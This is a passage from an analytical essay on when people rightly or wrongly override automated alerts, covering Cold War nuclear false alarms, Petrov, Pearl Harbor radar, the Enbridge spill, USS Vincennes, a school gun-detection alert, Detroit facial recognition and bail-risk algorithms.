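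Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the response. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president. Within minutes, officers had looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations. Neither showed any missiles, so the officers canceled the alert.

Experience of what an attack should look like was little help that morning, because the simulation's designers had made it look like a real one. The false data in June 1980 were much cruder. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what went wrong. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to keep its lines to them open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the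 number of missiles would go. On 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display indicated that submarines had launched two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch but couldn't see what their own equipment was sending to others. SAC's controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching. After a while the Pentagon also began to receive warnings of submarine-launched missiles.

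Air Force staff told the investigators that all the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to try to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

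Ending a false alert could itself set forces in motion. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a telephone meeting that brings in more senior officials, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Following the conference's procedures, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

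### Why the sensor check was more than a hunch

In both years the decisive evidence came from checking the sensors directly. If hundreds of missiles had been in flight, the satellites and radars would almost certainly have detected some of them, whereas a computer or message fault would have left the sensor readings normal. The absence of detections was therefore far more probable with a false alert than with a real one. Several people in different places could also check the readings and agree on them, which they could not do with one officer's hunch.

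The sensor displays also met the stricter definition of an independent channel, even though NORAD's warnings normally depended on the same satellites and radars. Data from the satellites and from the Pave Paws radar, which was used to detect submarine-launched missiles, reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers. The false missiles of November 1979 came from test software, and those of June 1980 came from a chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages, so neither fault could affect the direct displays.

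The raw data was independent only of faults in the processing. If a satellite had registered something else as a launch, its raw data would have contained the same error.

Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of missile attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with the data arriving directly from the sensors, a check that officers had previously made on their own initiative. NORAD also gave its filler messages a different format and installed a display of what it was sending.

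### Brzezinski's telephone call

Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, described one of these alarms in his 1996 memoir. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles. A further call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to report that other warning systems showed no launches.

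Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the alert of 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. However, the hour in Gates's account does not match that alert. Forden puts it shortly before 9 a.m., and a 1979 press report preserved by NTI, *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack*, also places it in the morning. In that report, defense officials maintained that the alert had not been urgent enough to tell top officials about.

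Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, when SAC's first warning came at 2:26 a.m., which fits the hour much better. One would also expect the figure of 2,200 from a chip that was turning zeros into twos, though not the 250. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (6 June 1980) confirms that the earlier alarm led to a conference call in the small hours.

Some details may also come from a third night. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), newly released papers show that the Pentagon woke Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 over a single missile. Brzezinski told the story to Gates, who published it some sixteen years later, and either man could have merged two or three alarms. The claim that the alarm ended a minute before the planned call to the president is the least certain part, because Hart and Goldwater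 found that in June 1980 every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors' role is more certain, because Gates, Forden and the Senate investigators all say the alarm ended when other warning systems showed no launches.

### Mount Hebo and the Kuril Islands

The alarm that woke Odom in October 1979 came from a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, that scanned the Pacific for submarine-launched missiles. The radar had detected a rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, and the system reported a missile launch and a predicted point of impact. Odom told Brzezinski afterward that the experience was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

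NORAD's officers had dismissed the 1960 moon alert because no impact prediction appeared. At Mount Hebo one did appear, and the object on the radar was real. Hart and Goldwater give the cause but not the officers' reasoning for rejecting the report, so the case is weak evidence about outside knowledge. In principle, the officers could have checked the report against satellite data. The satellites should have detected a submarine missile shortly after launch, whereas an old rocket body has no burning engine to detect.

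Five months later, Soviet forces did launch submarine missiles, during a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The projected path of one missile spread wide enough to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom thought they had been prudent to convene it. A few more minutes of tracking resolved the alert, so officers didn't need to judge Soviet intentions.

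### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer discussed earlier, had less information to work with. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from the Oko satellites. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellites carried infrared sensors and viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle from almost 32,000 kilometers above northern Europe. At that angle, a missile that had climbed above the atmosphere's haze would stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from the ground would mostly fade on its long path through the air.

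Shortly after midnight, the sun, the satellite and the missile base at Malmstrom, Montana, lined up. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. This is Forden and colleagues' best guess from the geometry. Petrov told Time that a six-month investigation had found the same cause.

The system reported one launch, then four more. Chatham House, a London research institute, says the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

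Petrov's best-known reason for rejecting the alert was the small number of missiles. He had repeatedly heard in briefings that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, and he concluded that nobody starts a war with five missiles. This background knowledge was reasonable, but he had to apply it while the count was still rising, when he could not know that it would stop at five. Soviet leaders also feared a "decapitating" strike against the leadership, which might need far fewer missiles than an attack on the whole country.

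The argument also depended on how the clouds happened to lie. Forden thinks that if the glare had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. Petrov's rule would not have protected against that false alarm, even though glare would have caused it too.

Petrov's second reason was his knowledge of the equipment. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that worked on the system's algorithms, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Chatham House reports that a dozen of its satellites had already failed. The top reliability rating was better evidence about this particular alert. It made Petrov suspicious because the system should not have been technically able to give that rating in those conditions.

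The lack of radar confirmation probably gave Petrov little reason to reject the warning, because he made his decision only about five minutes after the alarm began. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that radar operators had told him they saw no missiles. But the Soviet Union had built the satellites because they could give about 30 minutes' warning, compared with about 15 from ground radars, which could see a missile only after it rose above the horizon. When Petrov decided, the radars would probably have shown nothing even if the missiles were real. If they had still shown nothing ten minutes later, that would have been strong evidence of a false alarm.

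His other checks did not help either. Readings from additional satellites appeared to confirm the attack, and bad weather prevented a visual check. It is unclear what those readings were, since Forden and colleagues describe satellites taking turns to watch the missile fields.

"I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post, in a quote reprinted with Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001). He put the chance that the attack was real at 50 percent, according to the full headline of The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*. If he meant that literally, his estimate was far below the console's highest rating, but the evidence alone did not determine what he should report. Reporting a false alarm at even odds makes sense only if wrongly confirming an attack would be worse than wrongly denying one.

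Petrov gave conflicting accounts of that part of the decision. In a 2016 interview that GBH (2017) published after his death, he recalled telling himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war. Time quotes a similar remark. But in the interview that the Times of Israel carried, he denied having had time for such thoughts and said the question was how far to trust the computer. The accounts differ on whether he was thinking about the consequences of an error or its probability. After so many years, he may not have been able to say which he considered first.

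It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for information. The note printed with their article in 2001 states this as fact, but in Forden's later account Petrov refused to pass the alert on. If the General Staff already had the warning, he was advising people who could see it themselves and had their own reasons to doubt a new system. Chatham House describes a Soviet policy of launching under attack rather than on warning alone, which would have required more evidence before anyone fired. Petrov's judgment was correct and took courage, but nobody can show that a different report would have started a war.

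### Requiring two types of sensor

American designers had tried to spare officers a decision like Petrov's by following the principle of "dual phenomenology," which means detecting the same event through two different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning engine, and radars detect radio waves reflected by a solid object. Sunlight on clouds can resemble an engine's heat but does not produce a missile's track on radar, and the moon can cause a false radar warning without resembling a launch in satellite infrared data.

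How much a second check helps depends on where the error arose. The table compares what officers could have learned from the raw data of the sensor that produced the alert, or appeared to, and from another type of sensor.

| Alert | Source of the error | Raw data from the same sensor | Another type of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Same error | No warning satellites yet |
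| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Radar track of a falling rocket body | Same error | No launch for satellites to see |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack in the computers | No missiles | No missiles |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Chip in the message equipment | No missiles | No missiles |
| Oko, September 1983 | Sunlight in the satellite's sensor | Same error | Radar silent, but too early to tell |

The Soviet response to the 1983 false alarm fits this analysis. In 1984, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. The sun could not dazzle both satellites at once, although both could still misinterpret the heat they detected.

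In January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway. To Russian radar operators, its flight resembled that of an American submarine missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion. President Boris Yeltsin activated the case that connects the Russian president with military advisers. Forden argues that Russia's satellites must have shown him that no massive attack was following, though this is inferred from their coverage at the time, not from a record of what Yeltsin saw. The satellites were watching missile fields in the United States, so they could help rule out a large strike from there but not a lone missile from a submarine.

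Some attacks leave little time for confirmation. Submarine-launched missiles can arrive in less than the roughly 30 minutes a land-based missile takes, and they could destroy many of the radars and command posts needed for confirmation. A strict rule that both sensor types must agree would also mean missing a real attack if either type failed. Hart and Goldwater describe the second sensor as a cross-check for ambiguous data, which leaves officers to judge how long they can wait for it.

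### Human safeguards

After the June 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alarm. He was confident that "human safeguards," meaning the officers who interpreted the warning data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly evaluated the false information the electronics produced.

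Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents, thought this far too complacent. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms had come at fortunate moments, and that officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis or if Soviet missile tests had been under way. He also saw the alarms as symptoms of poor design, while officials preferred to blame them on a cheap chip or a careless operator. Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. The Defense Department built a separate test facility only after that alarm, and it began operating in September 1980.

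Sagan's concern about missile tests was realistic, since the chip failed less than twelve weeks after the Kuril Islands exercise. If the two had coincided, SAC's officers would have called NORAD about false missiles and been told that the sensors were detecting real ones. The officers would probably still have worked out that the warning was false, because the numbers and locations would not have matched. But they would not have had their best reason for disbelieving the June warning, which was that the sensors were detecting no missiles.

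In that phrase, Brown also gave people credit for systems that engineers had built. On 3 June the officers at SAC had a second display that was still accurate and a telephone line to NORAD. Petrov had no radar that could help in time and no other command that could see more than he could. To correct the error, he had to rely much more on judgment than the Americans, who could use evidence.

Hart and Goldwater accepted that the controllers had dealt well with false data, but asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, a question Brown's assurance did not address. An officer who has just traced a string of impossible missile counts to a machine fault has good grounds to dismiss the next count too, even if that one is real. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had expressed a related worry after the November alarm, writing that false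 alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

### The alerts nobody remembers

Hart and Goldwater also counted the conferences that officers held from January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held 147 about detections that might threaten North America, and another 3,703 routine ones about other sensor readings or changes to the equipment. They convened the more senior threat assessment conference four times, for Mount Hebo, the simulated attack, the Kuril Islands launches and the faulty chip. They never convened the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

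Officers therefore routinely rejected possible attacks, about twice a week, and they were right every time. An officer who answered "false" at all 147 conferences without checking any sensors would have had the same perfect record as one who checked every sensor. The counts give some idea of how often the system raised false concerns, but because none of the conferences involved a real attack, they don't show how often good officers would dismiss one.

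The famous cases are an even narrower selection, because an officer's doubts attract attention when the alarm was serious and the officer was right. An officer who dismissed a real nuclear attack for equally sensible reasons might never have been interviewed about it. Harmless failures can also stay hidden. The public learned of a third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, only when a secret memo was released decades later.

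Much of the detail also comes from memory. Petrov's story first became public in the 1990s, through a general's memoirs, and most of the evidence about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave about 15 to 33 years after the event. By then he knew that he had been right and what had caused the alarm. Hindsight can make a vague unease sound like a set of reasons, and repeated questions from reporters probably added to this effect. The American cases have better records, but the officials who described them had an interest in sounding calm, including those who told reporters in 1979 that the alert had been "taken skeptically."

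These cases can show that a particular kind of check was possible, and sometimes that it resolved an alert, but they don't show how often doubting the machine is correct. The officer who wrongly dismissed the radar sighting before the attack on Pearl Harbor also had a plausible reason from outside the system.

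## Case reports: true alerts dismissed and sound doubts that had no effect

Kermit Tyler, an Army lieutenant, dismissed the radar sighting before the attack on Pearl Harbor. His knowledge from outside the system was true, and he reasoned much like the officers who rejected false missile warnings. His decision was a wrongful closure, an overseer's dismissal of a true alert. He accepted a harmless explanation without testing it against the details of the alert. Staff in a pipeline company's control room did the same in 2010, with far more time and data. In other cases, someone judged an alert correctly, but the people who acted on the alert never learned of that judgment.

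### The bombers Tyler was expecting

Radar was new to Hawaii in 1941. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, the Army did not move a mobile set to Opana, a hill in northern Oahu, until Thanksgiving Day. On 7 December two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were practicing with it when they detected approaching aircraft at 7:02 a.m. They reported this to the information center at Fort Shafter, where the staff had gone to breakfast and Tyler took the call. He told them not to worry. The privates kept plotting the planes until they lost contact at 7:40. The first bombs fell at 7:55, according to DocsTeach.

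Tyler believed the planes were B-17s, American bombers due that morning from San Francisco. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* recounts that a friend in the bomber force had told him that when such flights were due, a local radio station played Hawaiian music without a break so the crews could steer by its signal. Tyler had heard the music in his car on the way to his 4 a.m. shift. The bombers were in fact on their way, and they arrived during the attack.

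Tyler's reason was arguably better than Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles, because Tyler knew of particular aircraft due that morning, while Petrov was guessing at American intentions. On most mornings a large group of incoming planes would have had no innocent explanation, so Tyler's information made a radar echo much less alarming. But the station would have played the same music whether or not a Japanese fleet was also nearby. Only the details of the echo could show whether it came from the expected bombers.

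The most useful detail was the number of aircraft. *'Pearl Harbor' Man OK With Decision* (Dunford, 1999) describes a single squadron of American planes heading for the island, while the echo came from the first wave of a force of about 350. Dunford writes that the operator told Tyler of a "huge blip." The National Park Service's description of the call mentions neither a count nor a bearing, and it is uncertain whether Tyler received either. "Huge" may have meant little to him anyway. According to a summary of his oral history at the National WWII Museum, he was on his second shift, had no training beyond a brief orientation, and had never seen a radar scope.

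Invented figures can illustrate how much the size of the echo could have mattered. Suppose Tyler, allowing for the bombers, put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a squadron would produce an echo that large one time in fifty, and a major raid nine times in ten. The size alone would then multiply the odds of an attack by 45 and raise the chance to about 4%. That is ample reason to wake a senior officer, though it may be too low to justify scrambling every fighter on the island. According to the oral history, Tyler was not about to wake his commander at 7:15 in the morning, even though a needless call would only have disturbed the commander's sleep. The attack caused more than 2,400 American casualties.

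The bearing would have been a weaker test. The B-17s were coming from San Francisco, northeast of Oahu, and the Japanese planes from the north, but Tyler recalled that both flew in on almost the same course. The time also matched the bombers' expected arrival, so an officer who checked only direction and time could have become more confident in the wrong explanation.

Tyler could have asked the operators how large a group would produce such an echo, and whether they had ever seen one like it. They were still tracking the planes 25 minutes after the call. Elliott testified in U.S. Congress' *Proceedings of Joint Committee* that he and Lockard had been alone at Opana since noon the day before, so nobody senior was there to press the warning.

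### A ruptured pipeline and a harmless explanation

Tyler decided during one telephone call, but in July 2010 the control-room staff of Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, held to a mistaken explanation for more than 17 hours, even with a screen full of measurements. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs their decisions almost minute by minute.

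At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, a 30-inch oil pipeline split open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms appeared almost at once in the control center in Edmonton, Alberta, followed within about five minutes by a severe leak alarm from software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. An analyst who judged such alarms attributed it to column separation, a bubble of vapor in a line that oil does not completely fill. The alarm soon cleared, which reassured the operators, but it cleared because the pumps had stopped and, with no oil flowing, the software had no mismatch to detect.

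The analyst's explanation, column separation, was a sensible first guess. It can produce readings much like those of a rupture, and it is common when a line stops or starts. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline* reports that it had happened on this line three times in the previous year, most recently in June. Few of the staff had dealt with a real rupture, so they were relying on what they knew about how the alarm usually went wrong.

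Two quick checks would have counted against column separation as the explanation. It usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat, and the nearest significant rise is about 13 miles downstream. The alarm history showed that leak alarms on this line were rare. The staff had the elevation profile and the alarm logs on their own system, but the operators did not look at them before accepting the analyst's view.

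A better test came the next morning, when a new shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and leak alarms returned within minutes. Vapor should disappear as oil fills the pipe, and a shift leader calculated that this would take about 20 minutes. At about 5 a.m. the operator reported that that time had passed. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Pressure leaving the Marshall pumps had reached 486 pounds per square inch just before the rupture, but now it had not risen above 3. The operator told a colleague that the line must have drained badly during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two."

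The staff stopped the pumps but still attributed the alarms to column separation. When the on-call supervisor joined a telephone discussion at 6:35 a.m., the analyst said the leak alarm was false because the software was known to be unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the analyst had inferred column separation largely from the alarms. The supervisor thought either a leak or column separation was possible and approved another attempt. The operator pumped for another half hour, failed to raise the pressure above 4, and remarked, "Something about this feels wrong."

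The two restarts put another 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the oil spilled. By the time the NTSB finished its report, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

Enbridge already had a rule for this kind of uncertainty. Staff were supposed to shut the line down if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. The rule was useful because they could follow it without first diagnosing the fault correctly. But operators had become used to exceeding the limit, and that morning a shift leader relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. The NTSB also criticized Enbridge's procedures for not ensuring that staff ruled out a leak first, since a rupture is much worse than column separation.

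At 10:16 a.m. a shift leader asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. This active test would have taken little effort, but the manager saw no need for it. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that in such good weather somebody would see or smell a rupture. He was content to let the staff start the line a third time.

People had been calling 911 since 9:25 the previous evening. The first caller described a very strong smell of natural gas or "maybe crude oil." Firefighters searched, found nothing and left, but their detectors probably would not have registered the oil unless they were very close to it. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. None of these people contacted Enbridge, and its control center did not contact anyone in Marshall.

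A lack of outside reports is evidence against an alert only to the extent that a real event would have produced such reports. In a 2009 survey, only 23% of respondents living near Enbridge's pipelines considered themselves "very well informed" about pipelines in their community. A company could not count on such residents to identify the smell, work out whose oil it was and call the right number. A gas utility worker finally did so at 11:17 a.m., and within a few minutes Enbridge had begun closing the valves on either side of the break.

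### What USS Sides saw

One Enbridge employee, the operator of the terminal in Sarnia, Ontario, where the oil was supposed to arrive, had suspected a leak some hours earlier. He told investigators that he had raised the possibility with both shift leaders and the analyst. The analyst dismissed the idea, and the terminal operator, busy with other problems, did not pursue it. In 1988, a US Navy commander in the Persian Gulf reached a correct judgment on much stronger evidence but did not mention it.

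*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, describes the episode. On 3 July the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. The cruiser's crew identified the plane as an F-14 fighter and reported it as one to other ships, including the frigate USS Sides.

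David Carlson, who commanded Sides, tested the F-14 label in several ways. He ordered radio warnings, which the aircraft did not acknowledge. He then had his ship's missile radar aimed at it. A fighter would probably detect this radar and its pilot would likely react, but this aircraft flew on as before. It gave off none of the electronic signals expected of an F-14, and it was climbing gradually, as an airliner does after takeoff. Carlson concluded that it was a civilian plane.

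Radio silence was weak evidence either way, because a civilian pilot might not be listening on the right frequency. Vincennes itself sent ten warnings on military and international distress frequencies but none on the air-traffic control frequencies, where the airliner's pilot was talking to controllers for much of the flight. The radar test, the missing emissions and the steady climb were much stronger evidence, because each would have been surprising from a fighter on an attack run.

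Carlson assumed that the crew of Vincennes, whose Aegis system included the most sophisticated radar in the fleet, had better information than he did, so he kept his assessment to himself. Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The data that the Vincennes recorded were largely correct, and showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting only a civilian identification code. The crew misread and mislabeled them. Early on, an operator had picked up a military code, probably from an F-14 parked at Bandar Abbas, and attached it to the plane taking off. The air defense officer sensibly looked for outside knowledge by having a sailor check the airline schedule. But the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was 27 minutes late, and the sailor reported that there was no such flight.

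The numbers the ships used to label aircraft caused a second confusion. Vincennes had been following the airliner as 4474, but the computer switched it to 4131, the number Sides was using, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. When the cruiser's captain, William Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but Rogers and his crew thought it described a fighter diving toward them.

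Carlson's error was related to automation bias. Although he had not accepted the wrong label himself, he trusted that the cruiser's better equipment would lead its crew to correct it, and so assumed that they had understood their data. His assessment was valuable because Sides had tracked the plane with its own radar and its crew had not made the cruiser's mistakes. One sentence from him might have led somebody on Vincennes to notice that 4131 was climbing. It might also have failed, since Rogers was in a gun battle, one of his guns had just jammed, and his crew was convinced. The Navy's investigation judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, which did not include Carlson's opinion.

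### A canceled alert in Baltimore County

Reviewers at a Maryland school district overrode a gun alert and communicated the override, but police came anyway. The district uses software from Omnilert to search security-camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while waiting with friends for a ride home. Omnilert's staff looked at the images and forwarded the alert. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that four students have since sued, and that they allege the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

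Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a county police representative had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police arrived at 7:23. The students allege that officers drew their guns, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

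The reviewers cancelled the alert without any outside knowledge, by reading the images better than the software had. The principal did not know they had cancelled it. According to The Baltimore Banner's summary of findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as a separate text, which was easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

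Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district intended the notifications to principals for awareness only, but anyone who received the picture could pass it on. The first officers set out in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon." That description did not mention that the report had started with software or that three reviewers, one of them from the police, had rejected it.

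The system's record also gave good reason for doubt. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. Matthews cautions that not all the rest were plain errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, a principal who knew those figures might have confirmed the alert with the safety office first.

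Given what the principal knew, asking for help was defensible, because ignoring a real gun could be catastrophic. A lawsuit in Nashville alleges that the same product failed to detect a handgun before a fatal school shooting in January 2025. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, takes a harsher view of the Kenwood incident, alleging that company staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. The inspector general found that the school system's procedures let a canceled alert reach the police as if it were active.

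The district promised more training, and the inspector general recommended holding it twice a year. More usefully, the inspector general also advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts, and to have staff view them in Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing. A cancellation notice stamped across the picture itself would have reached the principal without relying on a frightened person to remember a procedure, as training does.

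### Independent evidence in Detroit

Detroit police arrested people after facial recognition software matched a face from a crime scene to a photograph on file. The ACLU of Michigan counts three known wrongful arrests, all of Black people. Robert Williams, one of those arrested, whom police accused of theft, sued the city in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on the technology when officers used it against him. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that general policies on technology, identification and arrests had applied.

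In a later case, a woman who was eight months pregnant said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. An investigator should have been able to check this easily by asking the victim whether the carjacker was heavily pregnant. After the accused woman's complaint, the police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

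Police had often treated a lineup as the other evidence, but a lineup can repeat the software's mistake. The software looks for the photograph most similar to the face in the crime image, so an innocent person it selects probably resembles the culprit. A witness may then pick that person because of the same resemblance. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time, an ordinary innocent person 10% and a close lookalike 50%. If the match alone leaves an even chance that the suspect is guilty and a witness then picks the suspect, an investigator who treats the lineup as independent evidence will raise that chance to 89%. The correct figure, which allows for the resemblance, is about 62%.

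Williams and the city reached a settlement in June 2024. The police directive attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) bars officers from arresting someone, or requesting a warrant, based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence," such as cellphone data, eyewitness testimony, a timeline of events or DNA. Officers must also have an independent and reliable basis for holding a lineup. They may not show it to someone who did not witness the crime, who could only compare pictures, as the software had done, and they may not tell the witness that facial recognition produced the lead.

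Eyewitness testimony is the doubtful item on that list, because a witness's confidence after seeing a lookalike's photograph is not independent of the match. A description the witness gave before the search, such as the robber's height or a tattoo, is independent.

The directive also requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve each lead. The department had introduced three sign-offs after the Williams arrest and called them independent. Three reviewers can catch a careless comparison, but they can all make the same mistake when they study the same blurred image.

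Each lead report must now include some information about how the search can fail. It must warn that if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, any match will be false, however close the resemblance. It must list features of the crime image that make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also state how many other photographs of the matched person the database holds, which can help an investigator test the match. If the search picked out one picture of a man and passed over five others of similar quality, the resemblance may be a coincidence limited to that one photograph.

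The arrest rule requires evidence that supports the match, so an officer could satisfy it without checking a suspect's alibi. Building a timeline would often reveal an alibi, but the officer may choose a different kind of evidence. The settlement also ordered the department to audit past arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead, using search records that began in February 2017. If the auditors find no independent evidence, the department must notify the prosecutor, who can act on the finding.

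## Records of overrides in courts, clinics, welfare offices and firms

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and companies have recorded many thousands of overrides, including routine ones that no one would write up as a case report. These records can show how often people improve on a machine's recommendation, but the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, no one can see whether the defendant would have come back to court.

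### Outcomes nobody can observe

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. Judges release 90 and detain ten. Nine of the 90 (10%) later miss court or are arrested again. If the judges had good reasons for the detentions, perhaps five of the ten would also have missed court or been arrested again, which would make the algorithm's true failure rate 14%. A researcher who counted only the released defendants would put it at 10%. This error favors the algorithm most when the judges have relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

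Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects child-abuse hotlines, because nobody learns what an investigator would have found in a home that none visited. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, add that the recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about. Hotline algorithms predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, but some children in danger need a different kind of help. A worker who overrides a low score for such a child may be right, even though the algorithm correctly predicted that the authorities would not remove the child.

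A fair comparison of judges with an algorithm also has to separate accuracy from strictness. A judge who releases only the safest-looking defendants will probably see little misconduct among them, even if the judge is no better than the algorithm at telling who is safe.

### Bail judges and a risk algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with both strictness and unseen outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm uses facts such as age, criminal history and current charges to score defendants from 1 to 6, separately, on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommends detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations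 to release.

For each judge j, the researchers estimated

ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j)

M_j is the share of the judge's released defendants who went on to miss court or be arrested. M_s(j) is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Because the judge and the algorithm release the same proportion, a difference between the two shares isn't due to the judge's strictness. A positive ΔM_j means that the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm.

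The second term includes people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained, so nobody observed what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rotating shifts to get around this. Among people arrested at about the same time, chance largely determined who came before which judge, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those defendants was close to the rate for the whole group below that score. The researchers plotted release and misconduct rates for all the judges, fitted a line and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this at a range of score cutoffs.

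They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (standard error 6 percentage points) and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is less certain (standard error 14 percentage points).

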